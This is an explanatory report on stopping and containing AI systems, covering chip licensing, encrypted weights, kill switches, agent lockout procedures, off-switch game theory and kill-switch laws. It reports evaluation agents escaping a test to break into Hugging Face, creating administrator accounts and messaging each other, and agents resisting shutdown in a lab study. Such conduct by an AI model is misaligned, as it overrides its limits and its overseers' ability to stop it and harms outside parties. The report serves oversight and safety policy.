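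On the other hand, an attacker gains less by tampering with a licensed chip than by extracting a model's key. A key extracted from one machine lets them copy the model without limit, but defeating one chip's licence check lets them use only that chip without a licence. To run a large model, they would have to repeat the attack on many chips. Licensing loses this advantage if the attack is cheap and quick to repeat.

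NVIDIA objects to central control. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure and invites attack. It cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from the 1990s. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* recounts that the government was to have access through keys held in escrow (copies kept by a third party). Researchers found flaws that could let others tamper with the system.

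Supporters can reply that a licence need not be secret or let anyone read the owner's data. Several bodies could share the power to sign, and owners could inspect the rules. These measures address the comparison with a hidden backdoor fairly well, but they don't resolve the worry about a single point of failure. Someone who stole enough of the signing keys could license any chip, and an attacker who disabled the service for long enough would stop every chip that depends on it.

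NVIDIA also has a commercial interest, since some customers might avoid chips that others can switch off. Its customers already trust it to some extent, because its attestation depends on keys that chain back to the manufacturer. In the same post, NVIDIA distinguished a hardwired switch from optional software that customers use with their knowledge and consent. Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for every customer, though checking a chip's location is a much smaller power than stopping it.

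A government that controls licence renewals could also abuse that power by refusing renewals to political opponents or shutting down another country's data centres during a trade dispute. NVIDIA compares a hardwired kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Requiring signatures from bodies in several countries would make abuse harder, as would a right to appeal before the old licence ends. But a country outside the group would have little reason to trust it, and would have a strong incentive to buy or build chips without the mechanism.

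A licence requirement would also not cover the chips already in use. If total computing power doubled every year and every new chip needed a licence, the old chips would provide one-eighth of the total after three years. That would limit who could train the largest new models, but the old chips could still run any model they can run now.

### Open and stolen weights

Key-based protection works only if no unencrypted copy of the weights has been published or stolen. Anyone with such a copy and suitable hardware can start the model without requesting a key from a server.

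AI models do not always need specialised hardware. Qwen3.6-27B, the open-weight model that copied itself across four machines in Palisade Research's demonstration, has about 27 billion weights, which take up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Compressing them to 4 bits each loses some quality but reduces this to 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card with room for working memory. Licences that covered only data-centre chips would therefore not restrict this model. They could still restrict much larger ones such as Llama 3.1 405B, which needs about 200 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight.

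If a developer means to keep a model private, encryption has to begin during training, when the weights first exist and can first be stolen. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10% to 13% during training, several times the slowdown for answering requests on well-tuned machines. A developer that saves time by encrypting only the finished model leaves earlier versions exposed for weeks or months. A late version may be nearly as capable as the one it releases. If someone steals that version, the developer can change its keys and policy for the finished model, but the thief can go on starting the stolen copy.

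## Kill switches, and keeping a stopped system off

Passwords, approvals and encrypted weights control whether an AI system can start. A *kill switch* is any means by which an authorised person can quickly halt one that is already running. A halted agent may restart within seconds if a timer or another program calls it, so a lockout is used to keep it off.

### Seven places to stop an agent

Suppose Maya sees that the bookkeeping firm's invoice agent is emailing the wrong client's customers. She could stop it at any of seven points:

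| Where Maya stops it | How fast it works | Side effects | What may keep running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request: cancel the model's current answer | Usually under a second | She loses the unfinished answer | The agent's program, which can send another request |
| Session: end the current job | Seconds | She loses unsaved work | Sub-agents with their own sessions, heartbeats and cron jobs |
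| Agent: close its program | Seconds | All of the agent's jobs stop | Background scripts, queued work and any supervisor program, which may restart the agent |
| Credentials: revoke its keys and tokens | Seconds, or until existing tokens expire | Other programs that share a key fail too | Work that needs no credential |
| Network: cut the connection | Seconds | Other programs on the connection go offline | Local computing, and jobs already handed to outside services |
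| Server: shut down the machine | Seconds to minutes | Every program on the machine stops | Sub-agents and schedules on other machines |
| Power: switch it off | At once, unless there is a backup battery | Files may be damaged, and everything on the circuit stops | Copies in other buildings |

The narrower stops disturb little else, but an agent can easily keep running after one. Its program may treat a cancelled request as a network fault and send the request again. If Maya ends the main session, a sub-agent can keep working through its half of the customer list.

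Shutting down the firm's server stops this agent's requests from reaching the model, but the model probably keeps running in a provider's data centre, where it also serves other customers. Programs on the server may also relaunch when the machine restarts or the power returns.

Queued work can continue despite all seven. If the agent has handed 60 emails to a mail service for later delivery, the service will send them even if the firm's office has no electricity. Maya should probably suspend outgoing mail first, because this stops the damage whichever program is causing it. She can then stop the agent.

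### Lockout and tagout in factories

Factory workers have a strict procedure for keeping a stopped machine off while someone repairs it. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its rule on this in 1989. A typical lockout goes as follows:

1. The workers identify every source of energy that could move the machine, such as electricity, compressed air or a raised weight, and warn the people who use it.
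2. They stop the machine with its ordinary controls.
3. They disconnect each energy source, for example by opening a circuit breaker or closing a valve.
4. Each worker puts a personal padlock on the breaker or valve, with a tag that gives the worker's name.
5. They release any stored energy by draining the air pressure, lowering the weight or discharging the electrical parts.
6. They try to start the machine. If nothing happens, they return the control to "off" and begin the repair.

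Afterwards, they check that nobody is in the way, and each worker removes their own lock. The machine can't start until every lock is off.

In *tagout*, workers attach only the tag, which warns people not to restore the power but doesn't physically prevent them from doing so. OSHA therefore generally allows tagout only if a lock won't fit or the employer can show that the tag protects workers equally well.

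OSHA doesn't accept a push button as a way to isolate a machine from its energy source. A button acts through the control system, and a fault in that system can start the machine again. A kill switch for an AI agent often has the same limitation, because it halts the program but leaves in place everything that could restart it.

### A lockout procedure for an agent

The firm can adapt the factory procedure for its invoice agent. It needs a list of the agent's triggers, credentials and sub-agents in advance, because it would be hard to compile one accurately while the agent is emailing customers.

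1. **Stop the agent.** Disable the supervisor program, then halt the agent and its sub-agents. Save the logs, checklist and memory files for the investigation.
2. **Remove every trigger.** Turn off heartbeats and cron jobs, end background scripts, disconnect the inbox and cancel messages scheduled with other services. Hold any queued work.
3. **Revoke credentials.** Include refresh tokens, the sub-agents' credentials and any accounts the agent created.
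4. **Confirm that nothing runs.** Check the list of running programs and the model provider's usage log, then try a trigger that would normally start the agent.
5. **Lock it.** Set the server to refuse every start until the people named in the lock have released it.
6. **Restart it.** Once they have all released it, issue new credentials, review the queued work and restore the triggers one at a time.

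For the test in step 4, Maya could send the kind of email that normally activates the agent and check that the provider records no new request. The provider's log is better evidence than a log on the firm's server, which the agent might have been able to edit.

Waiting to see whether the agent starts again is a weak test unless Maya waits longer than the longest interval between triggers. Half an hour without activity suggests that a half-hourly heartbeat is off, but a weekly job could still start the agent on Sunday.

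The lock that keeps a stopped agent off has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. A line in HEARTBEAT.md that tells the agent to stay off is only an instruction, because the program could still call the model.

If Maya, Tom and Priya's replacement each place a lock, all three must release their locks before the system can restart. This is stricter than threshold approval, and one absent person can hold up the restart. OSHA makes an exception that lets an employer remove an absent worker's lock after checking that the worker isn't on site and trying to reach them. The employer must then tell the worker before they resume work. The firm could use the same rule and record who invoked it.

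### How long a stop takes

The time from the first harmful action to the last one has four parts:

delay = detection + verification + action + spread of the order.

Detection lasts until a monitor or a person notices the problem. During verification, staff decide whether the alarm is real. Action is the time it takes to give the stop command, and spread is the time until the command has reached every sub-agent, server and copy. If *n* agents each take one action every τ seconds, a delay of *T* seconds allows about

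*nT*/τ

further actions.

OpenAI's August rule gives staff 30 minutes for verification before they are expected to pause the activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. OpenAI also described the rule in a letter to members of Congress. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’* dates the letter to 2 September, but Casar (2026), the Texas congressman who led the request for information, dates it to 31 August and his own reply to 2 September.

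The 30 minutes don't include detection. OpenAI's goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, so a pause could come an hour after that and still follow both targets. Suppose an agent takes one action every 10 seconds:

| Delay | Actions by one agent | Actions by 700 agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes, OpenAI's limit for verification | 180 | 126,000 |
| 1 hour, with the target for notification added | 360 | 252,000 |
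| 2.5 hours, as in OpenAI's incident of 20 September | 900 | 630,000 |

At this rate, Tom's 200 mistaken emails would take 33 minutes to send. A reviewer who used the whole half hour would save only 20 customers from getting one.

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the measured pace was much slower than in the illustration. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over nearly 108 hours between 9 and 13 July. All the agents together therefore averaged one action every 22 seconds, or about 82 in half an hour. The reconstruction includes only the actions that investigators could recover, and some periods were busier than the average. Even so, the illustration's figure of 126,000 is better read as an upper end than as a forecast.

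The number of actions is also a poor measure of harm, because one action that copies a secret key can do more harm than a thousand failed login attempts.

OpenAI wants to remove people from the most urgent decisions. Its engineers were working on automatic shutdown, according to the Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*, which is based on Reuters' reading of the letter. The technical report describes one form, which would end an evaluation if on-call staff didn't respond within a short time. In early September, the process still depended on people, according to The Next Web (2026).

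### Stopping the agents that attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of an AI developer having to stop its own agents. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, when they gained internet access and attacked Hugging Face in search of answers. OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates, with times in UTC:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
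| --- | --- |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage and a second alert, OpenAI took an internal service that the agents had compromised offline and revoked their credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
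| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and blocked new ExploitGym runs |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible, and OpenAI locked the weights |
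| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI found another saved version from the same family and shut it down |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its monitoring system sorted security signals with a language model, and a combination of these signals revealed the intrusion. Staff closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. They could shut the agents out of Hugging Face but couldn't stop them from running, because the agents were on OpenAI's servers and Hugging Face didn't know whose agents they were.

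OpenAI could have stopped the agents but didn't know about the attack. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, its monitoring tool detected the agents' activity inside OpenAI, but this seemed unrelated to the attack at first. Staff made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

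Neither company therefore knew the source until about nine days after the agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server. The public learned it on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported. The last recovered action against Hugging Face was on 13 July, six days before OpenAI first stopped a run, so OpenAI's kill switch came too late to protect Hugging Face.

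In OpenAI's own systems, about eleven and a half days passed between the agents regaining internet access and the alert of 19 July. Verification and action then took 5 hours and 34 minutes, and the order to stop took about ten more days to reach the last known version of the model. A 30-minute limit on verification and action would have helped by saving around five hours, but detecting the problem and spreading the order took far longer.

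Those five hours still gave an agent time to create an administrator account on an internal service. It did so at 16:48, nearly five hours after the alert, and staff deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began to stop the runs. During the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 such accounts and six containers (packaged programs) that the agents had started. Any of these could have remained if staff had only ended the runs.

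Confirmation is a separate step because a reported shutdown may be incomplete. Staff reported the models shut down on 23 July, but OpenAI stopped further training and use on 25 July and found another version on 29 July. It may have missed that version earlier because it received little traffic.

### Restarting too early

OpenAI had already interrupted the agents once, on 5 July. It took the compromised service offline, revoked credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service. These were sensible lockout steps, but OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the agents had internet access again just after midnight on 8 July.

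Part of the problem was that the people who approved the restart lacked information that others in the company had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that an internal team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders responsible for the July response didn't grasp the significance of this and treated the case as a security fault in one service, which they repaired.

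A factory-style lockout might have helped here, because everyone working on the problem places a lock. If the team that saw the messages in May had placed one, the evaluations could not have resumed until that team was satisfied too, but this would have required someone to know to invite them.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier alerts as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Casar similarly complains that the company let evaluations continue after both alerts. That is accurate for 27 June but omits the two-day interruption in July.

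OpenAI was more cautious after 20 July. It kept ExploitGym off, isolated the weights in restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Each type of work then needed its own review before it could resume. OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it.

OpenAI claims in its technical report that the monitoring now in place would have paged staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the new monitors read the models' written reasoning, and some agents had written that the attack was probably unauthorised. But OpenAI improved the monitors already knowing what had happened, so they may give less warning of a different kind of incident.

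### False alarms

An automatic kill switch removes the delay for verification, but it also stops harmless runs. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *H* the harm from letting a real breach continue while staff investigate, and *C* the cost of stopping a harmless run. Stopping immediately is better on average if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

If a mistaken stop loses work worth $2,000 and half an hour of a real breach does $50,000 of damage, it makes sense to stop whenever the chance of a real breach exceeds 3.8%. A pause that saves the run's state might cost only $200, because staff can resume the run where it stopped. The threshold then falls to 0.4%.

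However, real breaches may be an even smaller share of alarms. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 runs a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, while one real breach occurs every 100 days. The monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms for every real one, so *p* is about 0.1% and even an automatic pause isn't worthwhile. If a second monitor rejects 90% of the false alarms and keeps the real one, *p* rises to about 1%, which is enough to justify an automatic pause but not ending the run.

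A sensible policy would therefore be to pause a run on moderate evidence of a breach and end it on strong evidence. OpenAI's rule partly does this by making a pause the default when staff are uncertain. If staff had to prove a breach before pausing a run, the runs where a breach was hardest to prove would continue the longest.

A competitor or intruder who sends false stop orders can do considerable damage by halting a company's agents, even without stealing anything. The switch therefore needs to authenticate the person using it, preferably with a credential that still works when the ordinary login system is down. If one person can stop the system but restarting it takes several, an impostor could still interrupt it but couldn't restart it alone.

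### What else stops

Stopping a system may harm the people who use it, even when the stop is justified. If the invoice agent stops, late payments go unnoticed until Tom checks them by hand. At a hospital or a power company, a similar interruption could endanger people, so operators may have to move essential work to a simpler program or to staff before a planned stop.

The firm should keep a list of what depends on each agent and a manual procedure for the essential jobs. Tom needs to practise the procedure, because after a year of automatic reminders he may have forgotten how to send them by hand. A partial stop can reduce the disruption. If the fault lies only in what the agent sends, the firm could block its emails and let it keep reading payments.

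Dependence on AI is a particular problem when the people handling an incident need it themselves. Hugging Face tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Investigators would have the same problem if their company had just switched off the model they needed, so it is worth having another one ready.

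The kill switch shouldn't depend on the system it stops. In July, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and an agent with that access might be able to disable a switch that ran there. OpenAI's Control Room service is safer in this respect because the model stops if the connection is lost, but one fault in the service can also halt every job.

### The off-switch game

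A kill switch is more dependable if the system it controls has no reason to interfere with it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed when a machine would leave its switch alone. They were concerned that a machine with a fixed goal has an incentive to stay on, even without a built-in survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

The game has two players, a robot and a person. The robot can take a particular action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or presses the off switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain how much the action is worth to them.

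Suppose the robot estimates a 0.6 chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −10. Being off is worth 0.

| Robot's choice | Value if the action is good | Value if the action is bad | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a person who judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

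Waiting is best because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. If *U* is the value of the action, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. Here it is 6 − 2 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person always judges correctly, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

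The robot's incentive to wait weakens as it becomes more certain that the action is good. If it puts the chance at 0.99, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9, so the advantage of waiting falls from 4 to 0.1.

The result depends on several assumptions. The robot must aim only at what is good for the person and must be uncertain what that is. The person's decision must depend on the real value of the action, because the robot would learn nothing from a switch pressed at random. Waiting must also have no downside, which isn't true for a car about to hit something.

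### When the person makes mistakes

A real person sometimes presses the switch at the wrong time. Suppose the robot gives the action a chance *p* of being good and the person judges correctly with probability *q*. With values of +10 and −10, waiting is worth

10*pq* − 10(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 10(*p* + *q* − 1),

while acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1). When *p* is above one half, waiting is better only if *q* is greater than *p*. In the example, the person has to be right more than 60% of the time. If the robot is 95% sure, the person has to be right more than 95% of the time.

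In the paper's own model of mistakes, people are more likely to make them when little is at stake. The probability that the person allows an action worth *U* is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*U*/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable judge. At β = 10, the person in the example would be right about 73% of the time, and waiting would be worth 3.3. That is still better than acting, but the advantage has shrunk from 4 to 1.3.

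Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that the robot can't always trust the person to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is fallible, the robot will leave the switch working only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, as the comparison of *p* and *q* shows.

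This is troubling because the robot makes the comparison. If it overestimates itself or underestimates the person, it will disable the switch just when the person ought to use it.

### Carey's and Thornley's objections

Ryan Carey develops this problem in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). The game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a machine learns what a person values by interacting with them. Carey objects that the off switch depends on the designers having specified the machine's beliefs and goals correctly. An off switch is a last resort for when something has gone wrong, so it should still work if the designers made a mistake.

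Suppose a programming error makes the robot certain that an action is worth +10 when it is really worth −10. The robot expects 10 from acting. If the person is right 99% of the time, it expects only 9.9 from waiting for the person to decide, because it counts every press of the switch as a mistake. The error that makes a shutdown necessary therefore also leads the robot to disable the switch and take the harmful action.

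Carey would prefer a small, verified part of the system that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else. Even if the rest of the system has the wrong goals, it should have no incentive to remove or ignore this part, and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system could probably be described within the same framework, but the paper doesn't describe one.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a disagreement over whether a robot's ability to overrule people is a fault. Carey thinks it is, but Milli and colleagues consider it useful because blind obedience to a mistaken person can also do harm. The example of a toddler riding in a self-driving car supports the second view, since the car shouldn't stop whenever the child tells it to. But designers can decide beforehand not to give toddlers a switch, which is much less risky than letting the car decide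 during the journey which adults are competent to stop it.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raises a more general problem in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), which proves that agents whose preferences meet some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. More patient agents will give up more. The robot in the off-switch game leaves the button alone only while it expects waiting to be the better choice, so a change in its beliefs could change its behaviour. Thornley has proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down sooner or later, but nobody has yet shown that training can reliably achieve this in capable systems.

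These results concern idealised agents that calculate the value of every choice, which today's language models don't do in any straightforward way. Experiments are a better guide to current behaviour. In a laboratory test by researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, agents told to shut down another AI system tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3% of cases, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's *ИИ иска право на самозащита*. A company should therefore have an ordinary program carry out its stop orders rather than rely on one agent to shut down another.

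### Drills

A company can test in advance whether a stop works. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests the agent's part in this by taking a recording of an agent at work, inserting a shutdown request partway through and recording what the agent does next. The program around the agent gives it a way to shut down and a way to check the request's digital signature, so it can tell a genuine order from one that somebody planted in a document.

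The researchers applied it to seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, using programming tests and records of real developers' work. They also ran versions with unsigned shutdown requests, some of them planted in the task data. Both kinds of test are needed because an agent that obeys every shutdown request would pass the tests with signed requests but would also let any stranger stop it.

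A cooperative agent can save its work and tidy up before it stops, but the switch also has to work without the agent's cooperation. The firm needs to test this with a drill in which staff stop a real agent doing a harmless job. Maya might start an agent with two sub-agents, a timer and a few queued emails addressed to herself, then ask Tom to shut everything down without telling him where the triggers are. If one of the emails arrives the next morning, Tom missed a trigger.

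The drill should record each part of the delay separately. Some drills should take place at night or when the usual person is on holiday. Testing only the software would not have revealed the staff confusion that kept OpenAI's 20 September run going.

Even if 30 drills in a row succeed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. OSHA requires employers to inspect their lockout procedures at least once a year, but an agent's tools and triggers can change every week, so the firm would do better to repeat the drill after each significant change. It would also do better to include the restart, so that Maya can check whether the server blocks the agent from starting while one person's lock is still on.

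## Laws on starting, stopping and restarting AI systems

At the bookkeeping firm, Maya decides who may start the invoice agent, who may stop it and when to remove its lock. A more powerful system can harm people who have no say in the company that runs it, so lawmakers have begun to give some of these decisions to public authorities. They have focused on stopping systems. Few laws outside factories cover starting them, and almost none cover restarting AI.

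### Who may permit a start

The clearest rule on starting comes from European factory law. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, a machine may start only when someone deliberately operates a control made for that purpose. The same goes for restarting it after a stop, whatever the cause, and for significant changes in how it operates. There are two exceptions, and neither applies if it would create a hazard:

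- Someone may restart the machine, or change how it operates, by deliberately using a different device. On some machines, for example, closing the guard starts the next cycle.
- A machine in automatic mode may start, restart or change how it operates without anyone intervening.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the Machinery Directive of 2006 has essentially the same rule.

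A warehouse robot has to meet this rule, but the invoice agent doesn't, because it has no moving parts. If the rule covered software, a heartbeat would count as automatic mode, and the firm would have to ask whether an unattended start could be hazardous. That would be a sensible test for agents too. A half-hourly calendar check probably isn't hazardous, but an unattended start by an agent that can pay suppliers might be.

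Whoever controls the computer or account usually has the right to decide whether software may start. The US federal computer fraud law makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, which would normally cover an intruder who runs a model with a stolen key. The law is of little use against an agent that adds a task to its own checklist, because the owner gave the agent access to the computer.

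In the United States, a developer does not need the government's permission to release a model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But a government request can still delay a release. The law professor Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 that month at the administration's request, under protest.

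The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on 10 November, would come much closer to a licence. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the most powerful models before releasing or substantially changing them. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. With OpenAI's Control Room, by contrast, a model doesn't run if the service fails to respond. The bill's default protects developers from a slow agency, but a backlog at the NSA could let developers deploy a dangerous model.

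### Seven binding laws on stopping

Perez surveyed 40 instruments that govern AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping AI systems. Thirteen of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots, which resemble one another and contain no such requirement. If they are left out, the share rises from seven in 40 to seven in 27.

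| Law | Who can stop what | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Users' staff can interrupt a high-risk system; authorities can remove systems and models from the market | The system presents a risk or breaks the rules |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
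| Korea's Framework Act on AI | The science minister can order an operator to end a violation | An investigation finds a breach of safety duties |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall a system; state agencies can require suspension or recall | A serious incident |
| China's rules on generative AI | Regulators can suspend a service | The provider refuses to correct a problem, or the case is serious |
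| China's rules on human-like AI | The provider must limit or stop its service; regulators can order it stopped | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct a problem |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer has disabled the labelling of AI content |

Only EU law, Vietnamese law and the older Korean law provide a way to stop a running system. The other laws act on a service or a licence. For example, when a Californian provider revokes one customer's licence, the model keeps running for everyone else.

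Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must build the system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. The Act doesn't define "safe state", so it is unclear whether halting the program is enough when an agent has 60 emails queued at an outside service.

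The company using the system must suspend it if it presents a risk, but no public authority can shut it down directly. Separately, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

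Korea has had an emergency shutdown provision since 2020. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the science minister include emergency shutdown among the minimum protective measures and recommend that developers and providers adopt it. The head of any central agency can require developers, providers or users to activate it, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. Since adoption is only recommended, a company without a shutdown function could plausibly argue that it has good cause. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across central government and no body is dedicated to using it.

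### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main federal proposal in the United States is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. For new models, it is unclear whether the revenue has to come from that particular model. If it does, a model released in March would not be covered until the following January. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year and could fix this problem.

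Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from computing, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the services that rely on it to a backup. Under the text, only the first four measures are certain to become compulsory, although Anadolu Agency describes the milder ones as duties too.

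The secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
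- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without authorisation.

The last of these is very broad, because an agent that reorganises files without being asked is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The main limit is that any order must be proportionate to the incident, so the secretary could not shut down a whole model over an incident that minor.

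An order goes through the following steps:

1. The secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then issues the order.
2. The company carries it out "as soon as practicable", preserves the weights and operating records, tells users how the order affects them where possible, and confirms that it has complied.
3. The department checks compliance, for example by inspecting the company's site.
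4. The company may ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours. This doesn't suspend the order. If the secretary gives no answer within five days, the request fails.
5. The company may also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order within 60 days.

A company that defies an order could pay up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but about a seventh of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion, so a very large developer might find it cheaper to pay than to obey. The department could then ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which is probably the stronger threat. The bill also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, so a kill switch that failed during an emergency might lead to no penalty if the company repaired it the following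 week.

It is unclear whether the bill would have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. The bill covers only incidents that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside a test with a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's live servers were not a controlled environment. The bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exemption still applied. It would be better to limit the exemption to behaviour that stays inside the test.

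The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where the Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

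Those majorities are too small to override a presidential veto, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that kill switches could attract this much support, but he is less sure about them than about measures against the theft of weights. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring says the scope and timing of any AI law are uncertain under a divided government.

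### California's proposed emergency orders

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to be able to shut down a model completely, including its training and any derivatives they controlled. He now supports a kill-switch requirement. In September 2026, after several AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked other companies, he asked state agencies how to require a kill switch (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)).

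The state's Government Operations Agency answered in a report dated 16 November, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Newsom's office publicised it two days later in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The agency recommends letting officials order an immediate halt on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of a model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed.

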